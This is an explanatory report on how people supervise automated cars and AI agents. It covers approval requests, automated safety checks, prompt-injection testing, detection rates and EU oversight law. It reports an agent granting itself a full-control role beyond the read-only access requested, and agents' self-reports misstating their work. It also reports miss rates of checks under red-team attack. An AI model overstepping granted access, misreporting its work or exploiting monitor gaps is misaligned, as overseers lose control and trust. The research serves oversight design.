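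No trial seems to have shown that driver monitoring reduces crashes. Among the Subaru owners who used DriverFocus, 19 percent believed that an alert had helped them avoid a crash, but many of these events were probably close calls that would have ended harmlessly. At the human crash rate in IIHS's Waymo study, doubled to allow for unreported crashes, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would have about 0.24 crashes in three years. If alerts had saved 19 percent of drivers from a crash in that time, they would have prevented most of the crashes that such drivers could expect. Only 1.7 percent of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, and most respondents were over 60.

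Insurance data don't settle the question either. The Mazdas with the largest drop in claims had a driver attention alert, according to Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026). But they also had emergency braking for pedestrians, automatic braking in reverse and lane-departure prevention, so these data don't show how much the alert contributed.

On Volvo's test track, more than a quarter of drivers hit the obstacle when the car failed to brake, even though all of them had received reminders. This is a reason to doubt that reminders work, but no drivers were tested without them, so more might have crashed without reminders.

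Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet must drive about 65 million miles to show a 20 percent reduction in reported crashes, so a proper trial would be large. Manufacturers could run one by sending a stricter alert rule to a random half of their cars in a software update and comparing the two groups' crashes over the next year. They already send software updates to millions of cars.

### Telling people about limits and uncertainty

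The simplest information to give users is a description of what the system can't do. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues in which this raised trust in both a more capable and a less capable automated car. With the less capable car, it also reduced accidents, presumably because people knew when to take over. This is unusually good evidence because the researchers counted simulated accidents as well as collecting opinions. It also shows why trust alone is a poor target, since people were safer in the less capable car even though they trusted it more.

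A fixed description can't warn a driver when the car is having trouble. Helldin and colleagues showed drivers in a simulator how uncertain the car was as snow affected its view. These drivers trusted the car less than drivers without the display but took over faster when they had to, according to *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025). Other experiments in the 2023 review also found that current information about reliability works better than a fixed figure.

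In some experiments, such displays increased people's workload, and they led to overtrust when the uncertainty signal was itself unreliable. Overtrust may be the more serious problem for cars and AI models, which can report high confidence when they are wrong. A display that shows low uncertainty just before a failure gives the driver a reason to look away. But people don't always believe what a display shows. Rechkemmer and colleagues gave users a false figure for a system's reliability, and the users soon ignored it and relied on what they saw.

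In the 2026 skin-cancer experiment by Ventura and colleagues, some participants received the warning about rotated or blurred images. Others saw no examples, or examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or both. Compared with no examples, only the warning made a detectable difference to calibration, and only in some analyses. Whether people saw confident or unconfident examples didn't matter.

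Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than what they were told. The set of cases explained 31 to 33 percent of the variation in the gap between people's ratings of individual predictions and the classifier's actual performance, while the information they were given explained only about 3 percent more.

But much of this difference may come from how error is calculated. If everyone rated every prediction at 70 percent, people who saw a set of cases with 70 percent accuracy would have no error on average, while people who saw a set with 50 percent accuracy would be 20 points too high. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in error, although nobody had learned anything from it. Neither the set of cases nor the information had much effect on the ratings themselves. The set explained 6 to 7 percent of the variation in ratings, and the information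 explained about another 5 percent.

### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further, even though explanations should in principle be more useful than a confidence figure because people can check the reasoning.

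Explanations that persuade people to accept more of an AI's answers, both right and wrong, can easily leave accuracy unchanged. If someone accepts two more correct answers on questions she would have got wrong, and two more wrong answers on questions she would have got right, her score stays the same. She may still feel better informed, and a trial that measured only her trust or her agreement with the AI would make the explanations look successful.

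The researchers chose an AI that was as accurate as its users because this leaves the most room for a person and an AI to do better together than either would alone. If the AI were much more accurate, users would improve their results by accepting more of its answers, even if they couldn't tell which were correct.

Results elsewhere are mixed. The 2023 review cites one experiment in which visual explanations improved reliance and another in which explanations of single predictions had no effect on calibration. Lai and Tan found that explanations helped less as the task became harder. One likely reason is that people can use an explanation to catch an error only if they can recognise a bad explanation. Someone can easily see that an image classifier has based its answer on the background instead of the bird, but she can't as easily spot the flaw in a legal argument that cites cases she has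 never read.

### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, a designer can add a step that makes them think before they accept advice. This is called cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps with 199 people, who used an AI to choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some people had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for its suggestion, and some had to ask for it.

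People followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often with these steps than with ordinary explanations, though they still followed some. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced these errors most, so a company that tests designs by asking users which one they like would tend to drop the steps that protect them best.

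*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested one of these steps on specialists. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool, and some had to record their own findings before seeing the tool's. Those who recorded theirs first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. The step seems to have lowered their reliance overall without making them better at telling good advice from bad. With an accurate tool, this could do more harm than good. The task and users were too different for this to be an exact replication, but it shows that the benefit may not carry over from volunteers choosing ingredients to experts with opinions of their own.

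A forcing step also takes more time per prevented error as the AI improves. Suppose the step takes 30 seconds and stops half of the wrong answers that a user would otherwise accept. If the AI is wrong once in ten answers, users spend ten minutes on the step for each error it prevents. If the AI is wrong once in 100 answers, they spend 100 minutes. This may be worthwhile for a drug dose but not for a restaurant booking, so it makes sense to save such steps for decisions where an error would be serious.

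A required step doesn't guarantee that people will think. Claude Code's approval requests made people stop before each command, yet most of Anthropic's testers still approved a dangerous one. Stating one's own answer first is harder to do by habit than pressing a button.

### Practice with failures

People may miss failures because they rarely encounter them, and a direct remedy is to plant some. At many airports, software adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real bags. Whether or not the screener spots the image, the software then reveals that it was a test. This gives screeners regular practice and feedback, and gives their employer a measure of how much they miss.

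There is good laboratory evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several remedies, most of which failed. One that worked was to interrupt the search with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. Afterwards, people kept finding more of the rare targets even without feedback.

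Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to report one, not because they see less well. Practice restores that willingness, so it should increase false alarms as well as detections, which at an airport means opening more harmless bags.

Planted failures can also far outnumber real ones. If one bag in a million contains a bomb and the software adds a fake to one in 100, a screener sees 10,000 fakes for every real bomb, and she has to treat each one as real until the software identifies it as fake. The method also works only where a planted failure is harmless. Software can remove a fake image of a gun from a screen, but a carmaker can't safely put a stopped truck in front of its customers on a motorway, or stop their cars from braking for a real one.

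Training can show people an automated system's failures before they start the job. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people supervise a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid's rare failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but still didn't check everything they should have. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers supervising a coding agent improved in a similar way after they saw their earlier results.

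Neither experiment shows how long the benefit lasts. If trust recovers after a few smooth runs, as it did in Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant study, the effect of one training session could wear off long before the first real failure. Repeated practice would be safer but more expensive.

Practice without a failure has even weaker support. In *From Overtrust to Distrust*, 26 students drove a simulated Level 3 car after five minutes of practice, which included one request to take over. Those who trusted the car more got more done on a tablet while it drove, and were not detectably slower to take over. But everyone had the practice, so the experiment can't show that it helped. The car also announced each of the four takeovers with a voice and a symbol, and drivers who respond well to an announcement may still miss a silent failure.

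### Systems that estimate their user's trust

All of these remedies treat careful and careless users alike. An adaptive system would intervene only when a person's reliance seems wrong. Okamura and Yamada tested this with an automated aid for finding potholes. A cue appeared when people relied on the aid when its accuracy was low or did the job themselves when its accuracy was high. People who received these cues did better than people who saw the aid's performance all the time. Chen and colleagues built a robot that estimated a person's trust from their work together and chose its actions accordingly, which improved their joint performance.

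In both cases the system needs two estimates, one of the person's trust and one of its own reliability, and both can be wrong. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that makes the comparison explicit. It scores the person's trust, *H*, and the machine's trustworthiness, *M*, from 0 to 1, and calculates

gap = *H* − *M*

The chatbot classifies the user as trusting it too much if the gap is above a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the subject, and as trusting it too little if the gap is below the negative of that threshold. These thresholds are very narrow for such rough estimates. If *H* is 0.05 too high and *M* is 0.05 too low, the gap is wrong by 0.10, and the chatbot will warn someone whose trust is exactly right.

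Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. The machine's score began at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, so every session began with the user classified as trusting too little. One person in the legal group started at 0.658 before asking anything. That may have been a sensible estimate for a general chatbot doing legal work, but the standard message for people classified this way was that they could rely on the system.

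After that, *M* changed only when a hidden researcher recorded an event, such as a flaw they had planted in an answer. *H* depended mainly on whether the person accepted each answer, and much less on ratings. People can accept an answer because they are tired or because it doesn't matter, so *H* has the same weakness as other measures that infer trust from behaviour.

The chatbot's written warning to check its output carefully had almost no effect. When it appeared alone to people classified as trusting too much, *H* stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. Correcting a flawed answer for these people narrowed the gap between *H* and *M* in all six cases, because a correction raises *M* by design. In three of the six, *H* rose as well. The corrections improved the answers, but they don't show that anyone became a better judge of the chatbot.

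Ding and colleagues present the experiment as a test of their design, not of its effect on users, and acknowledge these faults. Better evidence about the person, such as where she looks or what she checks, could improve *H*. Improving *M* is harder because the system would have to estimate when it is likely to be wrong on the task at hand. Okamura and Yamada knew how likely their aid was to be wrong because they controlled its accuracy. A chatbot that could estimate this itself could withhold doubtful answers, and a car could slow down and ask the driver to take over, which would be simpler than managing the user's trust.

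## What the evidence implies for deploying AI assistants and agents

Most of the evidence on supervising automation comes from cars, cockpits and control rooms. Its usefulness to companies that release AI agents depends on how closely supervising an agent resembles supervising automation in those settings.

Supervising an AI agent has a lot in common with supervising a driving system. Serious failures are rare, so one person's clean record is weak evidence of safety. The supervisor has little to do and usually something else to attend to. Marketing may also raise expectations. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as "always-on agents that take on ongoing responsibility", which suggests a colleague more than a tool that needs watching. Teoh's telephone survey suggests that wording like this could matter, although it tested only the names of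 driving systems. The comparison fits assistants less well, because their advice has no effect until a person acts on it.

### Where agents differ from cars

A driver has seconds to correct a car's mistake, while a programmer can inspect an agent's code the next morning and restore the old version. A lapse that would be fatal on a motorway may take her an hour to fix. But she can't take back an email the agent has sent, or recover deleted data that nobody had backed up.

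An agent's failures can also stay hidden much longer than a car's. A driver whose car fails to detect a stopped truck finds out immediately. If an agent writes billing code that ignores refunds, as in one of the tasks set by Dissanayake and colleagues, the company may find out only when customers complain. With 20 refunds a day, it would have 20 wrong balances after one day and 840 after six weeks. Until the complaints arrive, the user has reason to think from her experience that the agent did well.

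Updates make a user's past experience with an agent even less informative. By the rule of three, 300 tasks without a serious failure rule out a failure rate above about 1 percent, but only for the version that did those tasks. The next version may be better on average but worse at the job a particular user needs it for. An agent can also get worse without an update. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because databases, data formats and other tools change around the agent.

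Every copy of an AI model can make the same mistake, whereas human workers mostly make separate ones. This is partly true of cars, since one fault can affect everyone who drives a car of the same design. A fault in an AI model can affect even more people because many companies build products on the same model. But a developer who pools records from many users can spot a fault that no single user would notice, and then correct it for everyone.

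Finally, an agent's description of its own work may be wrong. In their survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues cite a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. They contrast this with mathematical proofs that a separate program checks line by line. A user should therefore give more weight to a test result or an independent record than to the agent's summary.

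### Better agents and more delegated work

When a better machine makes its supervisor less attentive, the lost attention can cancel at most a 1/*m*-fold improvement, where *m* is the share of failures that people already miss. For *m* = 0.61, the share of silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the limit is

1/0.61 ≈ 1.6

As an example with an invented defect rate, say an agent leaves silent defects in 100 of 1,000 tasks and its users miss 61 of them. If a new version leaves only 50, users will miss at most 50, even if they stop checking altogether. Any reduction in defects of more than about 1.6-fold would likewise leave users with fewer missed defects per task than before.

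The limit depends on the task. In the same experiment, people missed 25 percent of the defects in one task and 92 percent in another, which gives limits of 4 and 1.1. The limit is much higher for a very careful reviewer who misses 1 percent, because their vigilance can fall much further.

This limit applies to each task, but people may give a better agent more work or more serious work. Total harm is

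*H* = *N* × *f* × *m* × *L*

where *N* is the number of tasks, *f* is the share with a silent defect, and *L* is the average loss from a defect that the user misses.

Suppose a user gives an agent 100 tasks a month, and the agent leaves silent defects in 10 percent of them. She misses 61 percent of these defects, and each missed defect costs her $20, so she loses about $122 a month. The next version has half the defect rate, so she gives it 300 tasks a month, including some that involve customers' money, and stops checking its work. She now misses all 15 defects a month, which cost an average of $100 each, and loses $1,500. If she had kept checking as well as before, she would still have lost about $915.

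She may still be better off. The agent has done three times as much work, and she might have made more mistakes doing it herself. But she can't tell from the agent's falling error rate alone. She would also need to know her own error rate on the same tasks and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Testing people and agents together

A developer could measure *m* before release by giving typical users realistic work, planting occasional errors and counting how many they catch. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers did this with dangerous commands. Without such a test, even a company that knows how often its agent fails can only guess how often users miss those failures.

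Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a restricted pilot into real use, much as aircraft need certification. Organisations could sensibly also require a minimum detection rate for the agent's supervisors.

The main objection is that such tests are slow, and developers update agents often. A small test can still be useful, since 100 people are enough to distinguish a 14 percent detection rate from a 90 percent rate. Developers could repeat the test when a new version changes what the agent can do or how it asks for approval.

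Another objection is that passing a test with planted errors may create false confidence, since real errors may differ. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers can game reliability metrics or use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early.

### What an approval is worth

Companies should count human approval as stopping only the share of errors that people actually catch. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous command once in 10,000 actions. If its developer assumes that users catch 99 percent of these commands, the developer expects one to get through in every million actions. If users catch 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, one gets through in about every 11,600.

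Nor can a company simply add the detection rates of two safeguards. Anthropic compared its testers' decisions with those of its automated check, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions. The published figures imply the following totals:

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

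The check alone stopped 89.0 percent of the commands, and adding the tester would have raised that to 89.6 percent. If the check's misses and the testers' misses had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they caught only six. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

A company also can't assume that users will see its approval requests. By June 2026, about 48 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had given it standing permission to run almost any command.

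The 13.6 percent figure may not apply everywhere, because the testers had nothing to lose. An engineer changing her own company's live database may be far more careful, so each company should measure the rate in its own setting. Even where the detection rate is low, approval can still keep a person informed or make clear who is responsible.

### Fewer requests, and actions people can undo

Anthropic estimates that fewer than 1 percent of agents' actions are irreversible, so asking for approval only before consequential steps would spare users most of the approval clicks. People may also read the requests more carefully if they see fewer of them.

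But someone has to decide which steps are consequential, and the answer often depends on context. Uploading code, for example, is routine if the store is private but a leak if it is public. One user at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. The automated check detected the mismatch, but if it had classified the step as routine, the user might never have seen the error.

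Fewer approval requests won't make people good at judging them, either. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Telling users what they stand to lose, such as "this will delete 4,000 customer records with no backup", would probably work better than only showing them the command, but developers should test that too.

Making actions reversible depends less on someone paying attention when the agent acts. An agent can save drafts instead of sending messages, work on a copy of the data, or move files to a folder where the user can restore them. Another option is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure it for each new capability.

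Reversibility helps only if somebody discovers the mistake in time. If a company keeps backups for only 30 days, they won't help with a defect it finds after six weeks. Some harm can't be undone at all, such as the disclosure of a password or medical record. Users may also check less if they believe they can undo everything. That would be reasonable if they were right, but dangerous if the undo button covered most actions and not all of them.

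### Publishing error rates by task

Individual users can't measure rare failures, so developers could publish failure rates for particular jobs, such as issuing refunds, editing spreadsheets or changing a live database. This would help people decide which jobs to trust an agent with. A single overall score can't do that, and it can hide severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time may cause a catastrophe in the other 1 percent.

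The main risk of publishing error rates, as Tesla's safety claims illustrate, is that a company can make almost any product look good by choosing the tasks, the definition of an error and the comparison group. Companies should therefore state which version they tested, describe the test, report minor and severe errors separately, and give a margin of uncertainty. An outside group should be able to repeat the test. The rates would still go out of date quickly, and many users would never read them. Organisations choosing an agent for thousands of employees have more reason to read them, and could use them to decide which tasks to allow.

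### When to remove the supervisor

Sometimes the safest choice is to stop asking a person to supervise. A supervisor makes the system safer only if the errors she catches (the machine's error rate *e* times her detection rate *c*) outnumber those she causes by intervening wrongly (*w*):

*e* × *c* > *w*

Suppose an agent makes ten harmful errors in 1,000 tasks. Its supervisor catches four and causes one by overruling a correct decision, so supervision reduces the total to seven and is worth keeping. A later version of the agent makes one error in 1,000 tasks. If the supervisor still catches 40 percent of errors and still causes one, supervision raises the average total from 1 to 1.6.

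Anthropic's data support replacing routine approvals with an automated check, which is still a form of supervision. However, when Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with artificial examples, it missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic improved it and 7 percent afterwards. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower.

In another test, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents read, a technique called prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the check on. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4 percent, but the attempts were ten repetitions of each of 72 scenarios. If repetitions of a scenario usually turn out the same way, the bound for a new scenario is closer to 4 percent. Anthropic still advises people to review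 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when it works alone. One that succeeds at 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but would be unacceptable where its output takes effect without review. Showing that severe failures are rare takes much more evidence. To rule out a rate above one severe failure in 100,000 tasks, an agent would have to complete about 300,000 tasks without one. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. That rate is too low to demonstrate by counting failures alone, so aviation engineers also model how a system could fail.

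Removing the supervisor causes problems besides errors. As Bainbridge warned about factories, people lose the skill to take over, and somebody still has to notice if the automated check stops working. Random audits by people with time to investigate would probably be more useful than thousands of hurried approvals.

### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems or put them on the market to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy, and must address foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

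Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

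The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Whether software that changes every few weeks stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

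National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall into one of these categories, but a coding agent or shopping assistant usually would not.

The AI Act's duty to make people aware of automation bias looks weak, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also argues that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning exists much more easily than that an overseer remains aware of the bias. A measured detection rate would be easier to enforce, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require one.

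Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, describes Green's alternative, which would require institutions to justify and evaluate the AI systems they use, subject to democratic review. That would move the burden from the individual overseer to the organisation that assigned her, but institutions can also approve systems by habit.

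### What developers of consumer agents do now

OpenAI's early agents relied heavily on the user. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes confirmation requests before critical actions, along with monitoring and refusals of high-risk tasks. Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, asked permission before purchases and refused banking tasks, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* reported that Altman advised people not to use it for important tasks. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, tells users to keep monitoring it.

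By September 2026, OpenAI offered dots for ongoing work. Each dot has its own computer and uses the apps that its owner connects. Users choose what a dot may do alone and can add their own rules, and a separate check runs before it acts. Bonk (2026) reported in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* that OpenAI introduced Wallet in November, which lets agents make purchases for users. So safeguards have become more automatic while people hand over more consequential work, a combination that can raise total harm even if each task becomes safer.

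Anthropic has moved in the same direction. It began making the automated check the default in Claude Code in August 2026 and announced in October that it would extend this to most Claude apps. The check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This fallback is sensible, but it gives the decision to a user who may not have been following the work.

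### Could warnings about overtrust do harm?

Attention to overtrust could delay systems that are safer than people. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, point out that rejecting a safe and reliable system also has drawbacks, and can cause harm in medicine. Suppose a hospital handles 100,000 records a year, and an agent would make errors in 1 percent of them while staff make errors in 3 percent. Delaying the agent by a year would then leave errors in 2,000 more records. This comparison assumes the errors are equally serious.

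The objection is strongest where good comparisons with people exist, as they do for Waymo's injury crashes, and weaker for an agent that has passed a benchmark but has never worked beside the people it would replace. It also applies to some safeguards more than others. Joint tests can delay a release, but reversible actions and fewer approval requests make an agent easier to use. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25 percent more code changes, though the customers who adopted it may already have been the most productive.

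General warnings to distrust AI lower trust in good and bad systems alike, so people would lose some of the benefit of the good ones without learning to recognise the bad ones.

### Is trust the right target?

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* questions calibrated trust as a general goal. In its example, a hiker reaches a fork in foggy weather, and an AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, but it has no shelter, and she slips in a storm and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's answer was well placed, but she had asked about distance when she might have done better to wait, turn back or call an experienced hiker.

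The paper argues that calibration makes sense for "small-world" problems, where people know the options and can say which answer is right. In "large-world" problems, people only partly know their goals and the possible outcomes, and advice may change what they want. Measuring whether they trust the answer the right amount then misses the harder work of deciding what to ask. The paper proposes that AI help people clarify their goals and choose how to decide, including whether to delegate to AI at all.

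This fits some agent failures well. When a user told Claude to "clean up old branches", her trust in its ability to delete files didn't matter, because the request didn't make clear which files she meant. Asking her which ones would have helped more than displaying a confidence score.

The paper concedes that judging the process is hard, since few people would call the hiker's decision a success after her injury. It also disputes the claim that calibration only needs better mathematics, because the proposed mathematics assumes someone has already settled the options and goals. The argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show that tools built this way lead to better decisions.

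Many decisions given to agents also contain small-world parts, which have clear right and wrong answers. Nobody can say for certain which career a user should choose, but an agent that sends her application to the wrong employer has clearly made a mistake. Developers can count such mistakes and limit their damage without first measuring trust.
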